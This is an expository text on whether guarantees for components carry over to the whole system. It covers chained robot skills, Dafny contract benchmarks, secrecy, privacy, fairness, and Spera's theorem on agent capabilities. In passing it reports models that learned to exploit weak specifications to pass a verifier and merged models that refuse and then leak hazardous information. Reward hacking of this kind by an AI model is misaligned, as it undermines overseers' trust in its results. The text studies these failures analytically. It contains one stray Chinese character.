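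*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) measured how merging a model with its base model affects safety training. It tested Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B with mixtures ranging from 10% to 90%. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic language got worse and settled at about the base model's level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. A developer who ran only the hazardous knowledge test would therefore have missed the decline on toxic language.

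The paper argues that such a merger is inherently at least as safe as the base model alone. Its measurements are broadly consistent with this claim for two models and two tests, but the grip example shows why the claim can't be true of merging in general.

The choice of test also matters. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes merged models that first refuse a harmful request and then give part of the dangerous information. A test that looks only for an opening refusal would pass them. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends testing merged models with both standard benchmarks and adversarial tests, since their safety may vary across capability levels.

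### When the contract is wrong

Ariane 5's inertial units also met a specification that turned out to be wrong. It required a unit to respond to any software error by reporting the failure, storing the details and shutting down its processor, and both units did so. The designers of this procedure had random hardware faults in mind, where it makes sense to switch off a broken unit and use a healthy backup. But both units ran the same software, so an error in it left no healthy backup. The Inquiry Board noted that the supplier had only followed the specification it was given. Everyone wanted the rocket to know which way it was pointing, and the Board recommended that sensors should never stop sending their best estimate.

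The door contract has a similar gap, since it covers how far, how quickly and with how much force the door opens, but not whether the robot should open it. A robot could meet every line of the contract and still interrupt a confidential interview or leave a fire door open behind it. Raising the guaranteed probability from 99% to 99.9999% would make the robot open the door more reliably, including when the door should stay closed.

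People can look for such gaps by reading the contract with the actual use in mind and by running the whole system under realistic conditions. The Board called for both. It also asked that outside experts join the reviews and that reviewers judge the substance of the arguments instead of checking that verification had been done.

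## Guarantees for skills run in sequence

Suppose every skill in a library has the right contract and meets it, and a delivery calls ten of these skills in sequence. Whether the evidence about the individual skills also supports the delivery depends on the nine transitions between them.

### The matching condition

Every exit state of one skill must be an allowed entry state of the next. If $F_1$ is the set of states in which the first skill may finish and $I_2$ is the set in which the second may start, the condition is $F_1 \subseteq I_2$.

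The door contract guarantees how far the door opens, but not where the robot's arm ends up. If the corridor skill's entry condition requires a folded arm, the door skill can meet its contract and still leave the robot in a state that violates that condition. An engineer could add a folded arm to the door skill's exit condition, but would then need new evidence that the door skill achieves it. Widening the corridor skill's entry condition would instead require new evidence about the corridor skill. Adding a short skill that folds the arm would leave both contracts unchanged, but would introduce another step that can fail.

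The match between one skill's end state and the next skill's starting conditions has to cover everything that affects the next skill, including speed. In one experiment in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023), an agent rolls a ball through a labyrinth in which some rooms contain lava. A skill finishes only when the ball is within half a metre of a fixed point and moving at no more than half a metre per second. Without the speed limit, the ball could reach the right place and roll on into the lava before the next skill could stop it.

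Neary and colleagues apply a stricter rule to a library of skills that a planner may run in many different orders. For any two skills, either all exit states of the first are entry states of the second, or none are. The planner then only needs to know which skill just finished. If only some of the door skill's exit states suited the corridor skill, the planner would have to check the exact state, which a robot with a camera may not be able to do.

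If a program checks the entry condition before each call and stops when it is false, the parcel still doesn't arrive, so the stop counts as a failure.

### Why the guarantees multiply

Suppose that skill $i$ succeeds with probability at least $p_i$ from every one of its entry states, where success means reaching its exit condition within its time limit. If a chain of $n$ skills starts in an entry state of the first skill, and the matching condition holds at every step, then

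$$\Pr(\text{all } n \text{ skills succeed}) \ge p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_n.$$

The proof adds one skill at a time. Let $a_k(s)$ be the probability that the first $k$ skills all succeed and that the last of them stops in state $s$. By the matching condition, every such $s$ is an entry state of skill $k+1$, so that skill succeeds from $s$ with probability at least $p_{k+1}$. Adding over all states gives

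$$\Pr(\text{first } k+1 \text{ succeed}) = \sum_s a_k(s)\,\Pr(\text{skill } k+1 \text{ succeeds from } s) \ge p_{k+1} \sum_s a_k(s) = p_{k+1}\Pr(\text{first } k \text{ succeed}).$$

The probability is 1 before any skill has run, and each skill multiplies it by at least its own $p$. Neary and colleagues prove a more general version, in which a planner can choose among several skills at each point.

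The earlier figure of 43% for getting through four doors assumed that the skills fail independently, but the proof does not require this. If the robot has at least an 81% chance of getting through a door from every state in which it may meet one, its chance of getting through all four is guaranteed to be at least 43%, even if its failures are related.

"Every entry state" is a strong requirement, however. If a dirty lens makes the corridor skill fail more often, the lens's cleanliness is part of the state, and the guarantee has to hold for dirty lenses too, unless the entry condition rules them out. An engineer who describes the state only by the robot's position and tests with a clean lens has not shown that the guarantee holds from every entry state.

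### When a guarantee holds only on average

Suppose the corridor skill always succeeds when the robot starts in the left half of the doorway and always fails when it starts in the right half. A tester who starts 95% of the runs on the left measures a success rate of 95%. The door skill succeeds 100% of the time, so multiplying the two rates gives 95% for the sequence. But if the door skill leaves the robot on the right in half of the runs, the sequence succeeds only 50% of the time. If it always leaves the robot on the right, the sequence always fails. The matching condition holds in both cases, because both halves of the doorway are allowed entry states.

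Besides applying the coverage factor, a tester can start the corridor trials wherever the real door skill stops. Multiplying the two success rates then gives a correct result, but only for this pair of skills. If the engineer later installs a faster door skill that meets the same contract but stops 20 centimetres further to the right, the corridor skill's old success rate no longer applies, even though the corridor skill hasn't changed. If the corridor skill's guarantee covered every entry state, the engineer could install any door skill that meets the contract without retesting the corridor skill.

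### Ten skills with a 5% failure budget

Suppose a delivery that runs ten skills in sequence may fail at most 5% of the time. If the engineer divides this allowance equally, each skill may fail at most 0.5% of the time, and multiplying the ten success rates guarantees an overall success rate of at least $0.995^{10}$, or 95.1%.

To support these limits by testing, the engineer approves each skill separately and wants at most a 5% chance that any of the ten approvals is wrong, which allows a 0.5% chance of error for each. If a skill's failure rate is above 0.5%, its chance of completing $n$ runs without a failure is less than $0.995^n$, which first drops below 0.5% at $n = 1{,}058$. The ten skills need 10,580 clean runs in total. Testing the finished delivery takes only 59 clean runs, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 5%.

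Approving the ten skills separately takes about 180 times as many test runs as testing the whole chain. There are ten skills to test, and each has to meet a limit ten times as strict, which multiplies the runs by 100. The rest of the increase comes from the higher confidence that each separate approval needs. Counted in test runs, separate approval is therefore worthwhile only if the same skills serve about 180 different chains, or if nobody can test the whole chain. Measured in robot time, the skills need to serve only about 18 chains. Each delivery runs ten skills, so 59 deliveries take as long as about 590 skill runs.

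The number of test runs needed also depends on what the engineer wants to claim. An engineer who cares about only one delivery route can test each of the ten skills 59 times. If the product of their success rates were below 95%, the chance that all 590 runs succeed would be less than $0.95^{59}$. But these tests support a claim only about the ten skills together. One skill might fail nearly 5% of the time, and a chain that called it ten times could fail about 40% of the time.

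| Test | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Chains that the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Each skill, with its own 0.5% limit | 10,580 skill runs | Any chain of up to ten calls |
| Each skill, as part of one set | 590 skill runs | Chains that use each skill at most once |
| The finished delivery | 59 deliveries | This delivery |

Only the test of the finished delivery avoids the problem of averages, because in that test each skill starts wherever the previous one left the robot. The other two results apply to a chain only if the starting states in the tests were representative of those in the chain, or if each skill is equally reliable from every starting state. A tester who can run the whole delivery safely should therefore do so, even after testing the skills separately.

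Often there are too many possible chains to test each one. If three of the ten skills can follow any given skill, there are $10 \times 3^9 = 196{,}830$ possible chains of ten. Testing each of them 59 times would take more than 11 million deliveries, while 10,580 runs of individual skills cover them all if the starts are representative. When an agent assembles a new chain for each request, nobody can test that chain beforehand because it doesn't exist yet.

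### Dividing a requirement among skills

An equal split of the failure budget is wasteful when some skills are harder to learn than others. Neary and colleagues let software choose the split. Their high-level model treats all states that allow the same skills as a single state. Skill $c$ leads to its next state with probability $p_c$ and to a failure state with probability $1 - p_c$. If every $p_c$ is a true lower bound on that skill's probability of success from all of its entry states, the real system succeeds at least as often as the model predicts.

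The software can also use the model to work backwards from a requirement. It treats the values of $p_c$ as unknowns and looks for the set with the smallest sum that still lets some plan meet the requirement. These values become the training targets. After each round of training, the software replaces guesses with measured success rates and calculates new targets. Once a skill has used up its training allowance, the software treats its measured rate as the best that skill can do.

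In the first experiment, an agent had to cross a grid labyrinth with at least 95% probability. One action in ten went wrong, and touching lava ended the run. The initial plan used four skills to go straight down through the lava rooms. One skill needed a 97% success rate but had reached only 88% at its limit of 500,000 steps. The software then switched to a detour of five skills that avoided the lava, with a target of 99% for each. The product of these five rates is 95.1%, just above the required 95%. The software trained no skills outside these two routes.

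The whole process took about 1.5 million training steps, compared with about 30 million for an ordinary agent that learned the task as a single policy. Neary and colleagues note that this comparison is unfair because their system starts with the entry and exit conditions, which contain much of the solution. Their original version, *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021), required the agent to see the full state. In the later version, an agent that saw only images of its surroundings also learned the task. Its skill for the difficult lava room reached 94%, the model predicted 91% for the whole route, and the software again chose the detour.

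Neary and colleagues tested reuse by arranging the same six rooms into four different labyrinths for the rolling ball. Each policy received the ball's position relative to where its skill started, so it could work wherever its room appeared. Learning three skills for the first labyrinth took 150,000 training steps. The second labyrinth reused two of those skills and needed one new one. By the fourth, the system had already learned every skill it needed. Before the agent had taken any steps there, the model correctly predicted that the new route would meet the 95% requirement.

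This is good evidence that tested skills can support a prediction about a new combination, but the conditions were favourable because the rooms were exact copies and the physics never changed. The theorem also assumes that each $p_c$ is a minimum over all entry states, whereas Neary and colleagues estimated it from 300 runs with randomly chosen entry states, which gives an average. They acknowledge that the estimates are rough, especially for the ball, which can enter a room in infinitely many states.

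The predictions nevertheless came close to the measured results, probably because the entry conditions were narrow. When the ball always starts near the same point at low speed, the worst start isn't very different from the average one. An engineer can narrow the entry conditions deliberately, but this makes the previous skill's exit condition harder to reach. The previous skill also has to stop once it reaches that condition. Neary and colleagues assume that some mechanism stops it, but a robot that relies on a camera may not detect that it has arrived.

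### Chaining proofs for learned policies

Žikelić and colleagues get guarantees that hold from every entry state by using a supermartingale certificate, as described earlier, for each skill. In their method, CLAPS, the region where one skill ends is the region where the next one starts, so the matching condition holds and the proved rates multiply.

A user describes the task as a series of regions to reach and regions to avoid, possibly with alternative routes. Software turns this into a graph without loops, in which each link represents one skill. It then works forward from the starting region, which has a probability of 1. For each link, it searches for the highest success rate it can prove, then multiplies this by the highest probability it has for the region where the link begins. If several links lead to the same region, it keeps the largest product. It doesn't train skills that start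 from a region whose probability is already below the requirement, since multiplying by another probability can't raise it.

Žikelić and colleagues tested CLAPS on a simulated square of nine rooms, with random disturbances at every step. The agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite corner without touching a wall. A single policy for the whole journey sometimes hit the walls, and the software could not prove any success rate for it. When the researchers divided the journey into skills, the software proved success rates between 57.7% and 75.1% for nine of them. The best complete route used three skills with proved rates of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which gave a guarantee of 33.0% for the whole route.

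A 33% guarantee is too low to deploy a robot,但 the three policies probably do much better, since none of the simulated runs in the paper touched a wall. The result still matters because splitting the task made a proof possible where the direct attempt had failed. It also shows how quickly weak guarantees shrink when skills are chained. Three skills in sequence need a guarantee of 98.3% each to reach 95% overall. The logarithmic certificates described earlier reached 99.99% or more on other small problems, and ten skills at that rate would still guarantee 99.9% overall.

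The available proofs can also determine the route. The software proved success rates for skills leading into the bottom right room but not for a skill leading from there to the goal, so it couldn't use the path that looked simplest. CLAPS also needs a bounded set of states and, like the methods for single skills, a known description of how the system moves.

### When averages are enough

The method in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) doesn't require a known description of how the system moves. The agent travels through a map of rooms that it can explore only in a simulator. For each room and each exit, reinforcement learning produces a policy and a small model of the room. A statistical guarantee limits, with high confidence, the error in the model's estimate of the policy's performance. A planner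 uses these estimates to choose an exit from every room.

The guarantee is an average over the states in which the agent may enter a room. An average can be enough in this setting because the probabilities of the entry states depend only on the direction the agent comes from, not on what happened in earlier rooms. The average success rates for each direction can therefore be multiplied along a sequence of skills. Engineers can produce similar conditions in a real building by having the robot back into a docking plate between two skills, so that the second skill starts from nearly the same position every time.

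When a room has several entrances, how often the agent uses each one depends on the planner, but the planner needs the estimates before it can choose a route. Delgrange and colleagues estimate these frequencies with a planner that moves at random. If the final planner often uses an entrance that the random one seldom used, an average over all entrances may be misleading.

In tests in a grid world with moving obstacles, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm couldn't find a policy that reached the distant target, even with extra rewards to guide it. The combination of room policies and planner succeeded with high probability, and its results were close to the planner's predictions.

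### Contracts between functions

Ordinary software has an exact version of the same rule. If function A turns any input that satisfies condition $P$ into an output that satisfies $Q$, and function B turns any input that satisfies $Q$ into an output that satisfies $R$, then running A and then B turns any input that satisfies $P$ into an output that satisfies $R$. If both functions are proved correct for every input that satisfies their conditions, each step succeeds with probability 1, so the guarantee does not weaken as the chain grows. The difficulty is writing contracts in which each function's output condition satisfies the next function's input condition.

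*Agentic Model Checking* (2026) illustrates this with a small function that reads four bytes from a given memory address. An AI agent first proposes the precondition that the address must not be null. This is too weak, because a non-null address may have fewer than four readable bytes, so the agent strengthens the precondition to require four. Every function that calls this one must then make sure that four bytes are available. A caller that processes network packets can do so by checking the packet's length, but only if the stated length is correct. Outside programs can call this packet-processing function directly, so the library's code can't guarantee that the length is correct, and whoever uses the library must ensure it instead.

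Strengthening a precondition makes a function easier to prove correct but harder to use. On a benchmark that tests one function at a time, this has no downside because nothing calls the function. In a chain, the previous function has to guarantee the extra condition.

### DafnyCOMP

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, tested whether language models can write contracts that fit together. Their benchmark, DafnyCOMP, contains 300 programs of two to five functions each, in which each function's output becomes the next one's input. The programs are written in Dafny, a language in which contracts are part of the code and an automatic verifier tries to prove them. The researchers removed the contracts from each program and asked the models to write new ones that the verifier would accept. A solution always existed, because Dafny had verified the original program.

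Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the 13 models tested, solving 7% of the programs in eight attempts. Most models solved less than 2%. Models had passed the verifier in more than 58% of cases on earlier benchmarks of single functions. Nearly all the answers were valid Dafny code, so syntax explains little of the difference. The paper gives an average of 3.69% for DafnyCOMP, but the scores in its table average about 1.3%. Xu and colleagues (2026) report lower scores in the published version, where the best model solved 2% of the chains in eight attempts. That version adds 100 programs in which the calls branch, and these were also difficult.

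The researchers analysed 900 failures and attributed 39% to contracts that were too weak to support verification of the rest of the program. In one case, a function correctly added up the digits of a number, but its contract didn't state that the result was at least 0. The next function required an input of at least 0, so the contracts violated the matching condition and the verifier rejected the program. A digit sum is never negative, but the verifier can use only what the contract states.

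A further 22% of the failures came from contracts or proof steps that contradicted the code. One model's output included the false claim that 0 is at least 1. Another 14% came from arguments that failed partway, such as a claim about a loop that holds at the start but not after each repetition. The remaining quarter included syntax errors and proofs that ran out of time.

If a model handled each function independently with a 58% chance of success, it would get three functions right about 20% of the time. The actual scores are much lower, so the number of functions can't be the only cause. Mismatched contracts are one likely cause, but the tasks also differ. In DafnyBench, the best-known single-function benchmark, the model gets the contracts and fills in the missing proof steps, while in DafnyCOMP it has to write the contracts. A fairer comparison would remove the contracts from each function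 separately, then from the whole program.

Xu and colleagues blame the architecture of current language models, partly because larger models and models trained for reasoning did no better, but this conclusion goes beyond their evidence. They also suggest that the main problem may be a shortage of training data, since public repositories contain few verified programs with several functions. Yan, Che and colleagues report that small models trained with feedback from the verifier beat strong competitors on the DafnyComp benchmark, which favours training over architecture as the explanation.

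### Results since DafnyCOMP

The models tested on DafnyCOMP date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the leading systems of late 2026. Results on single functions have improved a lot, partly through better use of the verifier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored at most 7% on DafnyCOMP, passed 86% of DafnyBench with *DafnyPro* (2026), a system that gives the model hints and removes unhelpful proof steps. *SkillForge* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reached 91.6% with GPT-5.5 on 178 tasks that start from a plain-language description. Neither result measures whether the contracts of several functions are compatible.

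SkillForge is itself a chain of skills. A language model carries out six of them, such as writing a contract, finding a missing fact about a loop or repairing the code, and a fixed program chooses the next skill from the verifier's error messages. Nobody has shown that any of these skills is reliable, but every program SkillForge returns is verified, because Dafny must first accept the whole program. A complete check of the finished product can replace guarantees for the steps that produced it, but no such check is available in advance for a robot's delivery.

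However, the check is only as good as the contract, and one of SkillForge's six skills can add preconditions. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, found a related problem when training models to write Dafny programs. The average reward for passing the verifier rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. After Tan removed the faulty tasks and let the models respond to the verifier's messages, the pass rate on the remaining tasks rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. A function with a weak contract can pass the verifier but guarantee almost nothing that the next function can rely on.

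Newer tests come closer to real software. *P³* (2026) introduces Lean4Commit0, a benchmark drawn from 108 open-source libraries, in which several functions must jointly satisfy a condition. For example, a function that looks up a record must return what another function stored. Tan's Dalek-Bench uses proofs from a cryptography library, and early results on it were weak. By 2026, however, AI agents had written the large collection of security software with machine-checked proofs described earlier. This suggests newer systems can make many contracts fit together when they have time to respond to the checker's feedback, although the project doesn't provide a success rate.

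The order in which an agent writes the contracts may also matter. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) describes a method for C libraries that starts from what the whole library must do. It works down through the callers to decide what each function must guarantee, first in ordinary language, and then writes the formal contracts from the bottom up. With this method, an agent would add the guarantee missing from the function that adds up digits, because the next function needs it. An agent that looked at the function alone would have no reason to add it.

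## Which safety properties carry over to the whole

Matching contracts can show that a chain of skills will finish its job, but not that it avoids doing harm along the way. An engineer who has checked every skill for some forbidden behaviour X might argue:

1. No part ever does X.
2. The whole does only what its parts do.
3. So the whole never does X.

The argument works if X is a single action by a single part. If no skill deletes files in any situation it can meet, and every action the agent takes belongs to some skill, then the agent never deletes a file. The argument fails if X takes several actions. Suppose X is sending payroll data to an outside address. One skill reads the payroll file but never sends anything, and another sends messages but never opens the payroll file. Neither skill does X, but an agent that runs one after the other can. Each step belongs to some skill, but the sequence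 as a whole does not, so the second premise is false. The premise can also fail when parts act at the same time. Two robot arms that each press with at most 40 newtons can together press on the same person with 80.

How far a guarantee about the parts extends to the whole depends on the kind of property:

| Property | Example | When parts combine |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | At least one of two doors is closed | Carries over if every step of every part preserves it |
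| Rule about order | Never send after reading a secret | Can fail although each part obeys it |
| Secrecy | Public outputs reveal nothing about secret inputs | Can fail when secure systems are connected |
| Differential privacy | A published figure reveals little about any one person | Weakens by a known amount |
| Fairness | Equally qualified people are equally likely to see a job advert | Can fail when fair systems compete |

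### Invariants and rules about order

An invariant is a condition that holds in every state the system reaches. Suppose a clean room has an inner and an outer door, and at least one must always be closed. Let $I$ be the set of states in which at least one door is closed. If the system starts in $I$, and every step that any part takes from a state in $I$ ends in $I$, then the system never leaves $I$.

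The proof is by induction. The system starts in $I$. If it is in $I$ after $n$ steps, the next step belongs to some part, and that part's steps preserve $I$, so the system is still in $I$ after $n+1$ steps. The order and number of the skills don't matter. An engineer who adds a skill to the library has to check only the new skill.

The condition must hold for each step of a routine. Suppose two robots each follow the routine "check that the other door is closed, then open mine". Either robot alone keeps the room safe, but if both check before either opens, both doors end up open. The step "open mine" preserves the invariant only if the other door is still closed, and the earlier check doesn't guarantee that. One remedy is a lock that lets only one robot at a time check and open a door.

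"Never send after reading a secret" is a rule about the order of events, so the current state may not show whether the next step would break it. An engineer can turn it into an invariant by adding a flag, shared by all skills, that is set when any skill reads the secret. The invariant is then that no message has gone out since the flag was set. The reading skill preserves this, but the sending skill now fails the check because it would send a message whether or not the flag was set. The engineer can fix it by adding a precondition that the flag is clear. This is crude, since an agent that has read the payroll file can no longer send even an unrelated email. A finer version labels the data instead of the whole run, but then every skill that copies or summarises labelled data has to pass the label on.

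### Secure systems that leak when connected

Secrecy is harder to preserve. In a system whose inputs fully determine its outputs, non-interference means that deleting all the secret inputs would not change the public outputs. Many systems also make choices that their inputs don't determine. For these, *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) describes a more general condition called deducibility security, which requires whatever an outsider sees of the public events to be consistent with every possible sequence of secret inputs.

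Daryl McCullough, a co-author of that report, had studied how such properties combine in his 1988 paper *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*. The report gives a counterexample with two systems, A and B. Each receives and sends any number of secret messages until a public "stop" signal, which A sends and B receives. Each then publicly announces whether the total number of secret messages it received and sent was odd or even. Each system is secure on its own because it can send an extra secret message at any time before the signal, so an announcement of "odd" is consistent with any number of secret inputs.

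Connecting the two systems sends each one's secret messages to the other and A's stop signal to B. They exchange $m$ secret messages, while $a$ secret inputs reach A from outside and $b$ reach B. A announces whether $m + a$ is odd or even, and B does the same for $m + b$. If the announcements differ, $a + b$ must be odd, so an outsider knows that at least one secret input arrived. Each announcement alone hides the inputs because $m$ is unknown, but $m$ is the same in both, so comparing them cancels it out.

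Brackin and colleagues trace the failure to timing. If a secret input reaches B just before the stop signal, B has no chance to send a message that would disguise it. They define a stronger property, restrictiveness, which requires among other things that a system respond the same way to a public input whether or not a secret input came immediately before it. They prove that connecting two restrictive systems produces another restrictive system. Another solution is to limit the connections between systems. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that composition without feedback preserves non-interference, and gave a method of connecting systems that preserves it even with feedback.

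The problem also affects practical tools. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* studies a form of non-interference that tools such as Jif and SPARK Examiner enforce. It lets a secret affect whether a program makes progress, but not what the program outputs. Suppose one program prints "A" if a secret bit is 0 and otherwise hangs, while another prints "B" if the bit is 1 and otherwise hangs. Each program meets the condition on its own. If they run side by side and both get a turn, the letter on the screen reveals the bit. The paper shows that composition preserves a stricter condition, which also forbids leaks through progress.

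The induction for invariants can't be applied directly to secrecy, because secrecy depends on the whole set of possible runs. A tester can see from one run that an agent sent a message after reading a secret, but not whether it could have sent the same message after reading a different secret. McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* describes a system that can produce any public output with any secret input, so its outputs reveal nothing about the secret. If a developer removes possible runs until the system always repeats its secret input in public, the system leaks everything, even though each remaining run was possible before. Conversely, Mantel's *On the Composition of Secure Systems* (2002) shows that a combined system can have some secrecy properties that nobody proved for its parts, most simply when the secret and public components have no connection.

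### Privacy that weakens and fairness that fails

Differential privacy limits what a published result reveals about any one person, usually by adding random noise. A method satisfies it with parameter $\varepsilon$ if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. With two publications that use separate noise, the probability of seeing a particular pair of results is a product, so it changes by a factor of at most

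$$e^{\varepsilon_1} \times e^{\varepsilon_2} = e^{\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2}.$$

The parameters of successive publications add up. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one publication changes the probabilities by at most about 11%. Ten publications can change them by a factor of up to 2.7, and fifty by a factor of up to 148, which makes the guarantee nearly worthless. Because the loss is known, a system can keep a running total of it and stop publishing when it reaches a limit.

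The sum is correct only if the noise is fresh each time. Suppose an office publishes the number of staff on sick leave plus some noise, then publishes the number excluding Maria, with the same noise added. Each figure satisfies differential privacy by itself, but subtracting one from the other reveals whether Maria is on sick leave. As in McCullough's example, the two parts share the randomness that was supposed to hide the secret.

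Fairness doesn't weaken by such a simple rule, and components that are each fair can be unfair together. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, mainly use a definition in which people who are similar for some purpose must have similar chances of a good outcome. They consider two advertisers competing for one space on a web page. Suppose Ann and Bea are equally qualified for a job, and the employer bids to show its advert to each of them 80% of the time. A grocer bids for Ann 75% of the time and for Bea 25%, which is fair because Ann buys more groceries. If the grocer wins whenever both bid, Ann sees the job advert $0.25 \times 0.8 = 20\%$ of the time and Bea sees it $0.75 \times 0.8 = 60\%$ of the time.

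Changing who wins a tie doesn't solve the problem in general. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks with non-trivial measures of similarity, and any rule for settling ties, there are advertisers that are each fair alone but produce unfair results when they compete. Their simplest repair is to choose an advertiser at random first and let only that one decide whether to bid. If a fair coin makes the choice, Ann and Bea each see the job advert 40% of the time. But the space stays empty more often, 47.5% of the time for Bea instead of 15%.

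Even fair components that do the same job can form an unfair system. Suppose two students are similar enough that their chances of admission should differ by at most 10 percentage points, and each college has a 20% chance of admitting one and a 30% chance of admitting the other. If both apply to two colleges, their chances of at least one offer are 36% and 51%, a gap of 15 points. With ten colleges the gap shrinks to 8 points, because both will probably get in somewhere. Whether these fair colleges form a fair system therefore depends on how many there are. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components separately, without understanding the whole system, can't safely establish that the system is fair or that it is unfair.

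### Guarantees that conflict

Sometimes the parts' guarantees can't all hold at once. Suppose one controller keeps a robot at least 1 metre from the left wall, another keeps it at least 1 metre from the right wall, and the corridor is 1.5 metres wide. If $x$ is the robot's distance from the left wall in metres, the first controller requires $x \ge 1$ and the second requires $x \le 0.5$, so no position satisfies both. If the two controllers' commands are equally strong, the robot may stop in the middle, 0.75 metres from each wall, which violates both requirements.

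Both controllers may have correct proofs, but each proof assumes that nothing else steers the robot, which is false once both are installed. A program can catch this case before the robot moves by checking whether any position meets all the requirements. The robot must also be able to hold such a position. A corridor 2.1 metres wide leaves a strip of 10 centimetres, and a robot whose position wanders by 20 centimetres can't stay within it.

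### Spera's theorem

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) shows that the parts-to-whole argument also fails for the capabilities of AI agents. The model contains a set of capabilities and rules of the form "an agent with all of these capabilities also has that one". The closure of a set of capabilities $A$, written $\mathrm{cl}(A)$, is $A$ plus everything the rules add when applied until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability. Spera proves that the union of two safe sets can be unsafe.

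The proof needs only three capabilities. Let $u_1$ be reading the payroll file, $u_2$ sending data over the network and $f$ leaking the payroll, which is forbidden. The only rule is that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together give $f$. Then

$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}.$$

The first two sets are safe and their union is not, which proves the theorem.

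Two safe sets can have an unsafe union only if some rule requires two or more capabilities together. If every rule had a single precondition, each capability in the closure of the union would trace back, one rule at a time, to a single starting capability. That capability would belong to one of the two original sets, whose closure would already contain everything that followed from it.

Spera grants that the mathematics is old. The same effect is well known in logic and in models of concurrent systems, and security researchers have for decades studied attackers who combine harmless permissions. The paper's contribution is to apply this mathematics to agents, where developers often approve tools one at a time. A program can also use the model to test a proposed combination of skills quickly, since computing a closure takes time proportional to the size of the rule set. This works only if somebody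 has written down the relevant rules, because a missing rule can make an unsafe combination look safe.

To find out how common such rules are, Spera examined 900 records of tool use from two public benchmarks. In 42.6% of them (47.4% for ToolBench and 36.5% for TaskBench), at least one step needed several capabilities together. The condition the theorem needs is therefore common in these benchmarks, but the percentages don't measure how often combinations are unsafe. In Spera's example of booking a trip, finding the best price requires a flight search, a hotel search and the user's profile, and this combination is harmless. Part of the result relies on automatic labelling, and Spera plans to replicate it on two more datasets.

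Two of the paper's other claims are wrong, though neither mistake affects the main theorem. The paper states that adding capabilities brings diminishing returns, but in the example above $u_1$ and $u_2$ give one capability each and three together. It also states that deciding whether a given set is minimally unsafe, meaning that it is unsafe but removing any member would make it safe, is coNP-complete and so very hard in general. A program can decide this quickly by computing the closure of the set and of each subset with one member removed. Listing all minimally unsafe sets, however, can take very long.

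The theorem doesn't support Spera's further claim that better component design can't fix the problem. It shows only that some safe sets become unsafe when combined. If a developer redesigns the sending skill so that it reliably rejects payroll data, reading and sending can no longer together leak it, and the model no longer contains the dangerous rule.

### Starting from the whole

That redesign reverses the direction of the original argument. Instead of checking the parts and hoping that the whole is safe, the engineer writes down what the whole must never do and works out what each part has to guarantee. For the payroll, the requirement is that no payroll data leaves the company. One sufficient set of contracts is:

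- The reading skill labels everything it takes from the payroll file.
- Every skill that processes labelled data labels its results.
- Every skill that can send data out refuses labelled data.

If these skills are the only way to read the file or send data, the requirement follows by the same induction as for the two doors. Payroll data is always labelled, so the sending skills never let it out. None of the three contracts is a smaller version of the requirement. The contract for processing skills doesn't cover sending, and an engineer who tested a summarising skill by itself would have no reason to demand that contract.

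The same method works for the corridor. A requirement to stay at least 60 centimetres from both walls leaves a strip 30 centimetres wide. The engineer can then give the two controllers compatible limits or replace them with one.

Someone still has to think of the right requirement and find every way the system could violate it. If a later update adds a printing skill, information can leave the building on paper, which the old contracts don't cover. Adding the skill is safe only if whoever approves it recognises that printing is a form of sending.

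### Components that run at once

Components that run at the same time, unlike skills in a chain, affect each other throughout, so each component's contract has to describe how the others behave during the run. The standard method for proving properties of the whole from such contracts is assume-guarantee reasoning, which *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) credits to Amir Pnueli.

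Suppose a robot's base drives while its arm moves, and the robot must never tip over. An engineer proves that the base keeps the robot upright as long as the arm stays within 50 centimetres of the body. A second proof shows that the arm always stays within that distance. Together, the proofs establish that the robot never tips over. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves the general rule by contradiction. In this example, if the robot could tip over, the arm would still be within 50 centimetres of the body, by the second proof. The base would then have failed while its assumption held, which the first proof rules out.

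The rule can prove any safe system safe, because the assumption can always be a complete description of the other component. But a complete description saves no work, so using the rule well means finding a simpler assumption. *Decomposing Specifications of Concurrent Systems* gives an example with two processes. The first changes a number $a$ only while $a$ is larger than $b$, and the second changes $b$ only while $b$ is larger than $a$. To verify the first process, an engineer needs to know only that $b$ stays fixed while $a$ is larger, not how the second process calculates.

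Often each component depends on the other. The arm may stay close to the body only if the base accelerates gently, while the base may accelerate gently only if the arm stays close. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the two guarantees, the tempting rule is

$$(M_2 \Rightarrow M_1) \text{ and } (M_1 \Rightarrow M_2), \text{ therefore } M_1 \text{ and } M_2.$$

*A Logical View of Composition* points out that this reasoning is circular and not valid in general. For example, suppose two robots are at a narrow door, and each will eventually go through if the other does. If both wait forever, both statements are true, but neither robot gets through.

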